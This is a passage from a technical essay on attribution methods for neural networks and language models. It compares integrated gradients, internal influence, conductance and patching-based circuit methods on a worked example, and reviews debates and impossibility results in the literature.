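The covariance formula also works for a single entry of the input-by-unit table. Let IG_i(h_j) be the integrated gradient of input i when the quantity of interest is the activation of unit j. Then the part of input i's score that passes through the unit is

C_ij = IG_i(h_j) · I_j + Δx_i · Cov(D_j, ∂h_j/∂x_i).

For x1 and h1, the activation of h1 rises by 1 and this rise is split equally between the two inputs, so IG_1(h1) = 1/2. Multiplying by the influence of h1 gives 1/4. The covariance adds 1/8, for a total of 3/8, as in the table. Adding the entries over the inputs gives the formula for a unit's total conductance.

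Melander and colleagues derive a related way to divide the product of a unit's activation change and gradient among the inputs. They multiply IG_i(h_j) by the gradient at the input. Using the average gradient instead divides scaled influence in the same way, because the integrated gradients of h_j add up to Δh_j. To show which pixels contribute to the scores, however, they use the product of input changes and both derivatives at the input, which takes less computation.

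If every unit in the layer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the covariances disappear. Let W_ji be the weight from input i to unit j. This weight is the derivative ∂h_j/∂x_i at every point, so IG_i(h_j) = Δx_i·W_ji. Adding the entries over the units gives

IG_i = Δx_i · Σ_j W_ji · I_j.

In the example network, the layer before the ReLU satisfies this condition. It consists of z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, with an influence of 3/8, and h2 = x1, with an influence of 1/4. The input x1 has a weight of 1 in both units, while x2 has a weight of 1 in z1 and 0 in h2. So

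IG_1 = 1 · (3/8 + 1/4) = 5/8

IG_2 = 1 · (3/8 + 0) = 3/8.

A version without the factor Δx_i holds for every distribution of interest. By the chain rule, an input's derivative at each point is a weighted sum of the first-layer units' derivatives. The weights are constant, so the same relation holds for the averages. For example, an input's influence over a set of cat pictures is the weighted sum of the first-layer units' influences over those pictures.

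#### Solving for the units

We can also compute the influences from the integrated gradients. Dividing each integrated gradient by Δx_i gives a set of linear equations for the influences. In the example, the equation for x2 gives z1 an influence of 3/8. Subtracting this from 5/8 gives h2 an influence of 1/4.

The equations have a unique solution if the rows of W are linearly independent once the columns for inputs that do not change (Δx_i = 0) are removed. This means that no unit's weights on the remaining inputs are a linear combination of the other units' weights, which requires at least as many remaining inputs as units.

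The earlier pair of networks, in which two units both compute x and the output copies one of them, shows why independence matters. The two networks have different influences but the same integrated gradient for x and the same layer weights, so they cannot be distinguished using the equations.

When the solution is unique, it also gives the conductances. The activation change of each unit is Σ_i W_ji·Δx_i, which is 2 for z1 and 1 for h2. Multiplying these changes by the influences gives conductances of 3/4 and 1/4. This recovers every conductance in the layer from the integrated gradients and the weights, without running the network again. The weights are needed because, as found earlier, integrated gradients alone cannot determine conductances.

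### A separate distribution for each unit

A unit's conductance can also be an activation change times an influence if we are free to choose the distribution of interest. Suppose the activation of unit j only rises, or only falls, along the line, and ends at a different value from the one where it started. Then v_j(t)/Δh_j is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density on the line. The formula for conductance becomes

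C_j = Δh_j · ∫₀¹ D_j(t) · (v_j(t)/Δh_j) dt.

The integral is the influence of unit j under a distribution that gives more weight to the points where the unit changes fastest. For h1, this distribution is uniform on the second half of the line, where the sensitivity averages 3/4. For h2, it is uniform on the whole line, where the sensitivity averages 1/4.

If a unit's activation never reverses direction along the line, its conductance divided by its activation change must therefore lie between the lowest and highest sensitivity there. The ratio can fall outside this range when the activation does reverse, because v_j(t)/Δh_j is then negative in places and so is not a probability density.

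No single distribution on the line works for both h1 and h2. It would need an average h2 of 3/4 and an average h1 of 1/4. But h1 is at least 2·h2 − 1 everywhere on the line, so if h2 averages 3/4, h1 must average at least 1/2. The single point (3/4, 1/2), which is off the line, does give influences of exactly 3/4 and 1/4, but finding it requires already knowing the conductances.

The conversion from conductance to influence works through very short paths. Take a straight path that ends at x, and divide the unit's conductance by its activation change. As the baseline approaches x, this ratio approaches the sensitivity at x, because the sensitivity hardly varies on a short path. For h1 at the input (1, 1):

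| Baseline | Conductance of h1 | Change in h1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| (0.99, 0.99) | 0.0199 | 0.02 | 0.995 |

The sensitivity at (1, 1) is 1. Computing this limit for many inputs drawn from a distribution and averaging the results gives the internal influence under that distribution. Internal influence can therefore be computed from a full set of conductances on short paths, but not from one conductance on one long path.

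The method works only if the sensitivity is continuous at x and the unit responds to some change in the input there. On the lower half of the example line, h1 stays at 0 on every sufficiently short path, so the ratio is 0/0, even though the output would respond if h1 alone rose. That half of the line accounts for 1/8 of h1's influence of 1/2, and this part cannot be computed from conductance on short paths.

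### Where no conversion exists

Multiplying h1 by 10 and then dividing it by 10 inside g cuts its influence to a tenth, as shown earlier. Its conductance stays at 3/4, because the unit changes ten times as fast while the output is a tenth as sensitive to it. We therefore can't compute influence from conductance alone. Lundstrom and colleagues state the corresponding rule for inputs, affine scale invariance, which also allows a constant shift. They note that two earlier papers misstate it by applying the change of units twice instead of undoing it inside the function.

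Scaled influence stays the same when a unit's activation is multiplied by a constant, but it can change when the activation is transformed nonlinearly. Suppose the network stores √h1 and squares it inside g. The unit still goes from 0 to 1, and its conductance is still 3/4 because the chain rule cancels the effect of the transformation at every step. But its scaled influence rises from 1/2 to 8/15.

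Knowing the activation change as well as the conductance is not enough to find the influence either. We can add the term

c · h1 · max(1/2 − h2, 0)

to g. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), one of its factors is always 0: h1 in the first half, and the maximum in the second. The outputs, the integrated gradients, the activations and both conductances are all unchanged. The influence of h1, however, changes by c/8, because the output has become more or less sensitive to h1 in the half where h1 does not move. With c = −4, its influence is 0. Conductance takes no account of sensitivity to a unit that is standing still, so it cannot detect the difference.

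Going from influence to conductance fails most clearly when a unit turns back. Let x go from 0 to 1, with h1 = x(1 − x), h2 = x and f = h1·h2. The unit h1 rises to 1/4 and returns to 0, so its activation change is 0. Its influence is the average of h2, which is 1/2. The scaled influence is therefore 0, but the conductance is

∫₀¹ x · (1 − 2x) dx = −1/6.

The fall counts for more than the rise because it happens while h2 is large. The sensitivity increases at a constant rate while the speed decreases at a constant rate, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated. The gap therefore equals its upper bound, the product of their standard deviations, which is 1/√12 × 1/√3 = 1/6.

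In this network, we could still find the answer by subtraction, since h2 moves at constant speed and the two conductances must add up to 0. A slightly larger network removes that option. Let it have three units,

u = c·x(1 − x), w = −c·x(1 − x), h2 = x,

and let the output be h2·(1 + u + w). Since u and w cancel, the output is always x, whatever the value of c.

| | Activation change | Influence | Conductance |
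|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1/2 | −c/6 |
| w | 0 | 1/2 | c/6 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The integrated gradient of x, the activation changes and the influences are the same for every c, but the conductances of u and w can be any pair of opposite numbers. Using other distributions of interest does not help, because the influence of u and w is always the average of x, and the influence of h2 is always 1. So no formula can calculate a unit's conductance from the integrated gradients, the activation changes and the influences, even with the influences under every possible distribution. Conductance also depends on how the activation changes between its two endpoints.

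## Whether scores must add up to the change in output

A layer's conductances add up to the change in output if no connections skip the layer, but its influences usually do not. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize influence for this. Leino and colleagues, who had published first, replied in a later version of their paper that influences do not have to add up.

### The sign of a lone unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues base their objection on the earlier example in which a unit computes h = −x and the output equals h. Their argument has three premises:

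1. The unit is alone in its layer, so the whole change in the output passes through it.
2. A unit that carries the whole change should get a score that matches the change in sign and size.
3. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output changes by −1, but the unit's influence is +1, whichever inputs one averages over.

Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that influence is a poor measure of a unit's importance. The first and third premises are facts about the network, so the argument depends on the second, which is completeness applied to a layer of one unit. In the first version of the paper, they appeal to intuition for this premise. In the 2019 version, they list completeness as an axiom and treat the example as a violation of it. They also report wrong signs in a real network, the review classifier.

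The point about the sign needs only a weaker premise, that a lone unit's score should have the same sign as the change it carries. Someone could accept this without caring whether scores add up. But this premise conflicts with linear agreement, the first of Leino and colleagues' axioms, which sets the influence of h equal to its coefficient in the output. That coefficient is +1, however h responds to x.

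Multiplying the influence by the activation change gives −1, which is correct. For a single unit, this works whenever the activation changes at a constant speed, but otherwise even the sign can be wrong. Suppose h = x², and the output falls by 2 per unit of h until h reaches 1/4, then rises by 1 per unit of h. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1/2 and then rises by 3/4, a net gain of 1/4. But h reaches 1/4 halfway along the line, so the average sensitivity is (−2 + 1)/2 = −1/2. The activation change is 1, so the scaled influence is also −1/2. The difference of 3/4 between the net gain and the scaled influence is the covariance from the previous section.

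### The overshoot example

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is meant to show that gradient times activation can overshoot. The unit is h = x and the output is max(h − 1, 0). They put the input just below 1 and mistakenly take the gradient there to be 1, which gives the unit a score of almost 1. The gradient there is 0, so the score is 0, which is correct. The 2019 version repeats the mistake.

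Moving the input above 1 repairs the example:

| | Input 0.9 | Input 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × activation, as the paper calculates it | 0.9 | – |
| Gradient × activation, correctly calculated | 0 | 1.1 |
| Influence, uniform on the line | 0 | 1/11 |
| Scaled influence | 0 | 0.1 |
| Conductance | 0 | 0.1 |

The repaired example is a good objection to using the gradient at a single point, but not to scaled influence, which is exact here because h changes at a constant rate.

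Dhamdhere and colleagues correctly add that gradient times activation can also get the sign wrong. For example, the output |h − 1| falls from 1 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 1.1, but the gradient at 1.1 is +1, so the score is +1.1.

### The reply

Leino and colleagues respond that the objection already assumes completeness, which they see no reason to require of a measure of sensitivity. On this view, both scores for h = −x are right, because +1 is the sensitivity and −1 is the contribution.

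*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* points out that completeness lets one read each score as part of a known total, and so interpret the scores for a single input without comparing them with scores for other inputs. However, an influence also has its own meaning as a rate of response.

Leino and colleagues' second argument is that even measures that divide up credit need not satisfy completeness. They cite indices of voting power, which measure how much each member of a voting body affects its decisions. Their source is Straffin's chapter *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (2009, first printed in 1988), which relates the choice between two such indices to whether voters act independently.

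### A vote with three voters

Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. It passes if A and at least one of the others support it. If a, b and c are the probabilities that each votes yes, the motion passes with probability

f = a · (b + c − b·c).

The derivative of f with respect to a voter's probability is the chance that this voter decides the outcome. A decides it when at least one of the others votes yes, which has probability b + c − b·c. B decides it when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability a·(1 − c). Similarly, C decides it with probability a·(1 − b).

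To turn these chances into an index, we must average them over possible values of a, b and c. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, sets out Straffin's two ways of doing this. If all the voters share one probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley–Shubik index. This suits voters who judge motions by common standards. If each voter's probability is drawn independently, the average is the Banzhaf index. Straffin assumed uniform draws here too, but Leech shows that any independent draws with a mean of 1/2 give the same index.

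| Voter | Shared probability (Shapley–Shubik) | Independent probabilities (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 5/4 |

The Banzhaf total exceeds 1 because several voters can be decisive at once. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, either A or B could defeat the motion by switching.

The Shapley–Shubik index averages the gradient of f along the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so it is the integrated gradients of f, and its scores must add up to 1. The Banzhaf index is an influence whose distribution of interest treats the voters as independent. Completeness therefore comes from an assumption about how people vote, not from what it means to have power.

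Dividing each voter's Banzhaf index by the total makes the scores add up to 1, giving 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. But these scores are no longer the voters' chances of deciding the outcome.

The choice of distribution is partly empirical. If people vote at random, the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is proportional to 1/√n. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on American and European elections and found that the chance is roughly proportional to 1/n. A distribution of interest for a neural network likewise needs to be checked against the inputs the network receives.

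The voting example supports Leino and colleagues on completeness, but it does not resolve the objection about the sign. In the example, every vote changes from 0 to 1 and a yes vote never hurts the motion, so no index could have the wrong sign. Hidden units have this problem because their activations can fall as the inputs rise.

### Inputs unlike the data

Leino and colleagues also object that the axioms of integrated gradients do not keep the path close to the data. The straight line from a black image passes through dimmed photographs, and the line from a zero embedding passes through vectors that correspond to no word. Training may not have determined how the network behaves on such inputs.

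The example network shows how much this can matter. Let m be the average of x1 and x2, and add this term to the output:

16 · (x1 − x2) · max(1/4 − |m − 1/2|, 0).

The term is 0 whenever m is below 1/4 or above 3/4. If m is above 3/4 for every realistic input, the new network gives the same output as the old one on all of them and at the baseline. But the integrated gradients at (1, 1) change from 5/8 and 3/8 to 13/8 and −5/8. Influences averaged over realistic inputs stay the same.

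One remedy is to choose a realistic baseline. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt to a language model with a paired prompt that has a different correct answer. Both ends of the line are then realistic, but the points between them may not be, just as the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. The new baseline also changes what the scores measure.

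Another remedy is to bend the path so it stays among realistic inputs. Every path method satisfies completeness, so the scores add up, but how they divide the total can still depend on unrealistic inputs. Suppose that x1 = x2 in all realistic inputs, so the diagonal lies within the data. Adding c·(x1 − x2) to the output leaves it unchanged on the diagonal, but raises x1's score by c and lowers x2's by c.

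Internal influence has a similar weakness, as the bank loan example showed. Averaging over realistic inputs removes the effect of distant points such as dimmed photographs, but unrealistic inputs right next to the data still affect the scores.

Another objection applies to both kinds of score. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, plain gradients and integrated gradients both give weight to variables that have no statistical association with the target. For example, suppose x1 is a noisy measurement of the target and x2 is the noise alone. A good model computes x1 − x2, so x2 gets a nonzero score even though x2 by itself carries no information about the target. This is a fault only if the score is supposed to describe the data, because the model does use x2.

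### An impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if one feature changed slightly. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that a large class of scores cannot reliably answer such questions.

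The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. Under this condition, if f = f_1(x1) + … + f_n(xn), the score of x_j must be the score it would get from f_j alone. The condition follows from the linearity and dummy axioms introduced earlier. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and this condition, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

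With a single baseline, the two conditions force the score of x_j in an additive model to be f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j). The score depends on the function's value at two points, and its slope at x_j can be anything. Three functions of one input show the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: equals x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
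| B: rises in a straight line to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C: falls in a straight line to 0.9 at x = 0.9, then rises | 5 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

A and B have the same score, but raising x slightly from 1 increases A and decreases B. A and C are identical near the input but have very different scores.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary beyond the neighbourhood, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside it. A single baseline, such as a black pixel, must therefore lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them integrated gradients does reveal the slope.

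#### What "random guessing" means

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The sensitivity of this test is the chance of concluding that the output falls when it does, and the specificity is the chance of concluding that it rises when it does. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models in the class.

A person who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. These add up to 1, as they do for any other rate of guessing. By the theorem, no test that uses only the scores can have a total above 1. This holds for A and B because the score is 1 in both cases, so the test must return "falls" equally often for both.

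This result describes the worst case. It does not mean that the scores are random, or that they mislead half the time on trained networks, since training might rarely produce functions like B.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages. For the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They require only that xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline values, which is not enough to guarantee this result. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The result holds if the baseline values also average 0.

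They also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight standard datasets. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to random guessing, so completeness can't be the only cause of failure.

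One of their examples is a study of clinical trials that treated a Shapley value near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. The theorem gives a reason to doubt this inference, but it requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly apply if each rule is either present or absent.

#### Which scores escape

The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it shows with certainty whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Internal influence is not complete either, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But on the line from baseline to input, an input's influence is its integrated gradient divided by its change from the baseline. This influence is 1 for both A and B, so it does not distinguish them. Answering a question about small changes requires measuring the gradient close to the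 input. Conductance has the same limitation, since a hidden unit that copies x gets the same score as x.

Bilodeau and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem by Srinivas and Fleuret specifically about completeness. In a piecewise linear network, a complete score cannot depend only on the weights that apply at the input. For example, the function 3x has the same slope everywhere, but the contribution of x grows with its distance from the baseline.

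Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. If a model's output changes at a limited rate, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which the model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms.

The theorem needs little complexity, since B has only two linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) misjudges this when it dismisses the theorem as unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a model with many linear pieces. The paper gives its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

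#### Learned rankings

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method. The method learns a score for each component of a language model. At each training step, it picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and mostly replaces the others with their activations on the paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

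They first argue that the method satisfies neither of the theorem's conditions. Only the order of the components and the gaps between their scores matter. Adding 10 to every score changes neither, so the total has no connection to the change in output. The method also fails the condition on additive models. A single component has nothing to be ranked against, so its score stays at 0, and the condition would then force every score to be 0.

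This argument is weak, because violating the conditions does not make a score informative. Subtracting the average from a set of integrated gradients also destroys completeness, but the result contains no more information than the original scores. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are close to a multiple of these mean-subtracted integrated gradients, although the usual way of choosing k gives extra weight to the middle of the path. Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come mainly from further training.

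Arora and colleagues rely more on their second argument, that the method optimises the user's task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. On a public benchmark for finding the components that matter to a language model's answer, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. That is good evidence that the method works for the task it was trained on. But a ranking trained to preserve an answer may not show whether a slightly higher activation would make that answer more or less likely, which is the kind of question the theorem addresses.

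## The versions used on language models and the paths they follow

Researchers who study language models often want to know which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". They call those parts and the connections between them a circuit. The parts can be single neurons, whole feed-forward blocks, or attention heads, the subunits of an attention layer that move information between tokens.

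The usual way to test whether a component matters is activation patching. In this example, a second prompt, "The key on the cabinet", replaces the baseline. One copies a single component's activation from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. If the model's preference for "are" drops, the component matters. Each component needs its own run, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that even the small model GPT-2 has 32,491 connections to test.

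Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. Nearly all their formulas multiply a change in activation by a gradient, and they differ mainly in where they evaluate the gradient. In the example network, the input (1, 1) corresponds to the first prompt and the baseline (0, 0) to the second. A positive score means resetting the unit to its baseline value lowers the output.

### A single gradient

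Attribution patching uses the gradient at the input alone:

AP_j = Δh_j · ∂g/∂h_j (h(x)).

Both activations change by 1 and both gradients at (1, 1) equal 1, so h1 and h2 each score 1. Scoring every unit in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues point out that the method is gradient times input, an older method, under a new name.

In the example, the estimate is exact because h1·h2 is linear in each unit while the other stays fixed. Resetting either unit to 0 removes the whole output. If the output were min(2·h1, 1)·h2, resetting h1 to 0 would still remove all of it, but the gradient for h1 at the input would be 0.

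A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones. With nothing patched, it is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also 0. Attribution patching then scores every component 0, as Hanna and colleagues note.

Relevance patching (RelP), a more recent method, also needs only one backward pass, but it alters the gradient. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. In the example, this gives (1/2, 1/2), which adds up to the change in output.

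### Blending the inputs

Hanna and colleagues avoid zero gradients by averaging over blends of the two prompts. Nobody can blend two sentences, but one can blend their embeddings. For a single unit, the score is

Δh_j · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂g/∂h_j (at blended input k),

with m points on the line from x′ to x. This is scaled influence, so with many points it gives (1/2, 1/4). Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 and include the input itself but not the baseline. On the example, five points give 0.6 and 0.36, so h2 comes out almost half as large again as its exact value.

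The method has several names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call it AP-IG-inputs in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied it to attention heads, feed-forward blocks and up to 350,208 single neurons per model. A head or a block outputs a list of numbers, so its score is the sum of each number's change times that number's average gradient.

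A variant called expected gradients takes the gradient at one random point on the line for each pair of prompts. The average over many draws gives the same scores as the full sum.

Hanna and colleagues designed their formula for connections. In a transformer, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The score of the connection from u to v is the change in u's output times the average gradient with respect to v's input. Since u affects the model only through its connections to later components and to the final output, the scores of these connections add up to u's own score.

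The example network has three connections from inputs to units. The unit h1 reads x1 + x2 − 1, and the average gradient with respect to this sum is 3/8, as found earlier. The connections therefore score as follows:

| Connection | Change at its start | Average gradient at its end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
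| h2 to output | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first three scores equal the entries of the conductance table because inputs move at constant speed along the line. They add up to 1, but the scores of the two connections into the output add up to 3/4, so a quarter of the credit is lost between one layer and the next. Conductance would keep the total at 1, since it gives the units 3/4 and 1/4.

### Blending the activations

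Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, blend a layer's activations instead of the inputs. Their units are mostly features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many patterns, few of them active at once. The score is

Δh_j · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂h_j (h(x′) + α·(h(x) − h(x′))) dα.

This applies integrated gradients to g as if the layer were the input. In the example, as found earlier, this gives (1/2, 1/2). (Marks and colleagues approximate the integral with ten points, and their printed formula omits the division by ten, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

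Mueller and colleagues call this AP-IG-activations. It takes more computation than blending inputs, because blending one layer also changes every later layer, so each layer needs its own set of runs. With 5 points and 30 layers, it requires gradients at 150 points instead of 5.

The network may also never produce the blended activations. If a layer's units were x² and x, no input would produce (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the example network, the input (α, 1) produces each point (α, α) on the line, but of these inputs, only (1, 1) lies on the diagonal between the baseline and the input. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the method measures gradients at points where training may not have determined them.

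This can change the scores completely. Let d = h1 − max(2·h2 − 1, 0), which is 0 for every input on the diagonal, and add the term

max(d − 1/4, 0)

to g. The new term is 0 on the diagonal and close to it, so the outputs there, the influences and the conductances all stay the same. On the straight line between the activation vectors, however, d rises to 1/2 in the middle. The scores from blended activations change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

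Activation patching can have the same problem. Patching from a second prompt gives each component only values it really takes, which Mueller and colleagues cite as an advantage, but the combination of those values with the values of the other components may never occur. In the modified network, resetting h2 produces the activations (1, 0), where the new term is 3/4, so the effect of resetting h2 falls from 1 to 1/4.

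Arora and colleagues' method for learning a ranking of components leads to yet another path. It gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 and sets its value to

weight · (what the component computes now) + (1 − weight) · (its value on the other prompt).

The version of integrated gradients they relate their method to raises all these weights together from 0 to 1. That path is straight in the weights but can be curved in the activations, because changing earlier components also changes what later ones compute. Suppose the components in the example are h1, h2 and their product. When all three weights equal t, h1 and h2 both equal t, but the product equals t·t² = t³. The output is the product of the three weights, so integrated gradients gives each component 1/3.

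### Moving one unit at a time

Suppose only unit j moves, from its baseline value to its actual value, while the other units in its layer keep their values from the run on x. Everything after the layer responds as usual. Integrating the gradient along this path gives

∫ ∂g/∂h_j (a, other units as for x) da = g(h(x)) − g(h(x) with unit j reset),

where a runs from h_j(x′) to h_j(x). The equation is the fundamental theorem of calculus for a function of one variable, and it needs only the conditions on g stated earlier for paths that cross kinks. The right-hand side is the effect of activation patching. Integrated gradients along a one-unit path is therefore exactly activation patching, however nonlinear the network is.

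In the example, h2 stays at 1 while h1 moves, so the gradient is 1 throughout and h1 scores 1. h2 also scores 1, for the same reason. One can also start from the baseline run and copy in a single activation from the input. The other unit then stays at 0, so the gradient is 0 throughout and both units score 0, because neither can open the gate and supply the value by itself.

One kind of patching measures what a unit contributes when it changes last, and the other measures what it contributes when it changes first. With two units, these are the only possible positions, so the average of the two measurements is the Shapley value, (1/2, 1/2). With more units, the Shapley value also includes the unit's contributions at the positions in between.

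| Method | Activations where it measures the gradient | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Those of the input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RelP | Those of the input, with products halved | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AP-IG-inputs (scaled influence) | Those of blended inputs, weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Conductance | Those of blended inputs, weighted by the unit's movement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
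| AP-IG-activations | Blends of the two activation vectors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One-unit path, input run | The other unit stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One-unit path, baseline run | The other unit stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Notation can easily obscure the difference between one-unit paths and blended activations. In its main text, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines the method of Marks and colleagues with a formula that sets only one unit to a blended value. Read literally, that formula gives (1, 1) in the example and is an indirect way to compute activation patching. But Marks and colleagues say that they can process any number of units at once if none depends on another, and that the computation needed grows with the model's depth. This is possible only if the units of a layer move together, which gives (1/2, 1/2).

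### Knowledge neurons and truth neurons

The same ambiguity affects a well-known way of finding single neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in the language model BERT that express particular facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each feed-forward neuron by

w · ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂w (α·w) dα,

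where w is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that one activation. They kept neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, about four per fact.

As printed, the formula describes a path that varies only one neuron, starting from a baseline of 0. The integral therefore equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting that neuron to 0. Two evaluations of P would give this difference exactly, but Dai and colleagues approximate it with 20 gradients.

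Their reported running time suggests that they ran a different calculation. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and processing a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Moving each neuron separately would require about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or half a million a second, which is implausibly fast. Moving all the neurons in a layer together would require 2,160, or about 160 a second. In that case, the scores are those of blended activations, with zero in place of the second prompt's activations.

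The distinction affects how to interpret Dai and colleagues' main test. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by their activation. If the score is the effect of switching a neuron off, much of that result follows from how they selected the neurons. Doubling the neurons' activations raised the probability by 31%, which is better evidence because neither version of the path goes beyond the normal activation.

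*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons in six language models by how much more they support a true answer than a false one. The paper describes a straight path from a baseline input to the actual input, but its formula moves one neuron's activation from its baseline value to its actual value. If the inputs moved instead, multiplying by the total change in activation, as the formula does, would give (1/2, 1/4) in the example. Moving one unit's activation at a time gives (1, 1) if the other units keep their actual values.

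Li and colleagues justify the method by the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. When a path changes only one unit, completeness holds only for that unit, treated as the only input. Completeness can fail badly across a layer. In the example, the layer's scores add up to 2, although the output changed by 1.

The name "neuron integrated gradients" can also be misleading, because the Captum method of that name attributes the neuron's own activation to the inputs, regardless of how that activation affects the output. For h1 it gives 1/2 to each input, and for h2 it gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

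### Is the common formula wrong?

Two 2026 papers with Aryaman Arora as first author criticise the formula that multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* called the formula's path integral "misspecified" because it ignores how much the unit's activation changes in each step. In September, Arora and colleagues called the formula "technically mathematically incorrect" and named conductance as the correct version.

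The criticism is right as a statement about path integrals, because the common formula gives h1 a score of 1/2 when the correct sum is 3/4.

But the formula also has an exact meaning as an influence measure. Before the multiplication by Δh_j, it is the unit's internal influence, averaged uniformly over the line, which is the only measure that satisfies Leino and colleagues' axioms for that distribution. Multiplying by Δh_j gives a gradient-based estimate of how much the output would rise, on average, if one added Δh_j to the unit's activation at a randomly chosen blended input.

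In the example this estimate is exact because the output is linear in each unit separately. At the blended input (t, t), adding 1 to h1 raises the output by h2 = t, which averages 1/2. Adding 1 to h2 raises the output by h1, which averages 1/4.

One problem with this defence is that adding the full change to a unit that has already made most of it takes the activation outside its usual range. Near the input, for example, h1 would rise to almost 2. The axioms for influence also do not justify the multiplication, and a score defended this way is not guaranteed to satisfy completeness, although the name "integrated gradients" suggests that it does.

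Hanna and colleagues were trying to approximate activation patching, which neither formula does in general. For example, both give h2 only 1/4, although resetting h2 removes the whole output. The argument for using conductance to estimate patching relies on other networks, such as Wu and colleagues' sums of branches.

Arora and colleagues add that the two formulas agree strongly in practice, and suggest that activations in language models must therefore change by similar amounts at each step. The agreement alone doesn't establish this, because the formulas would also agree if the gradients were steady.

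### The argument from coordinate independence

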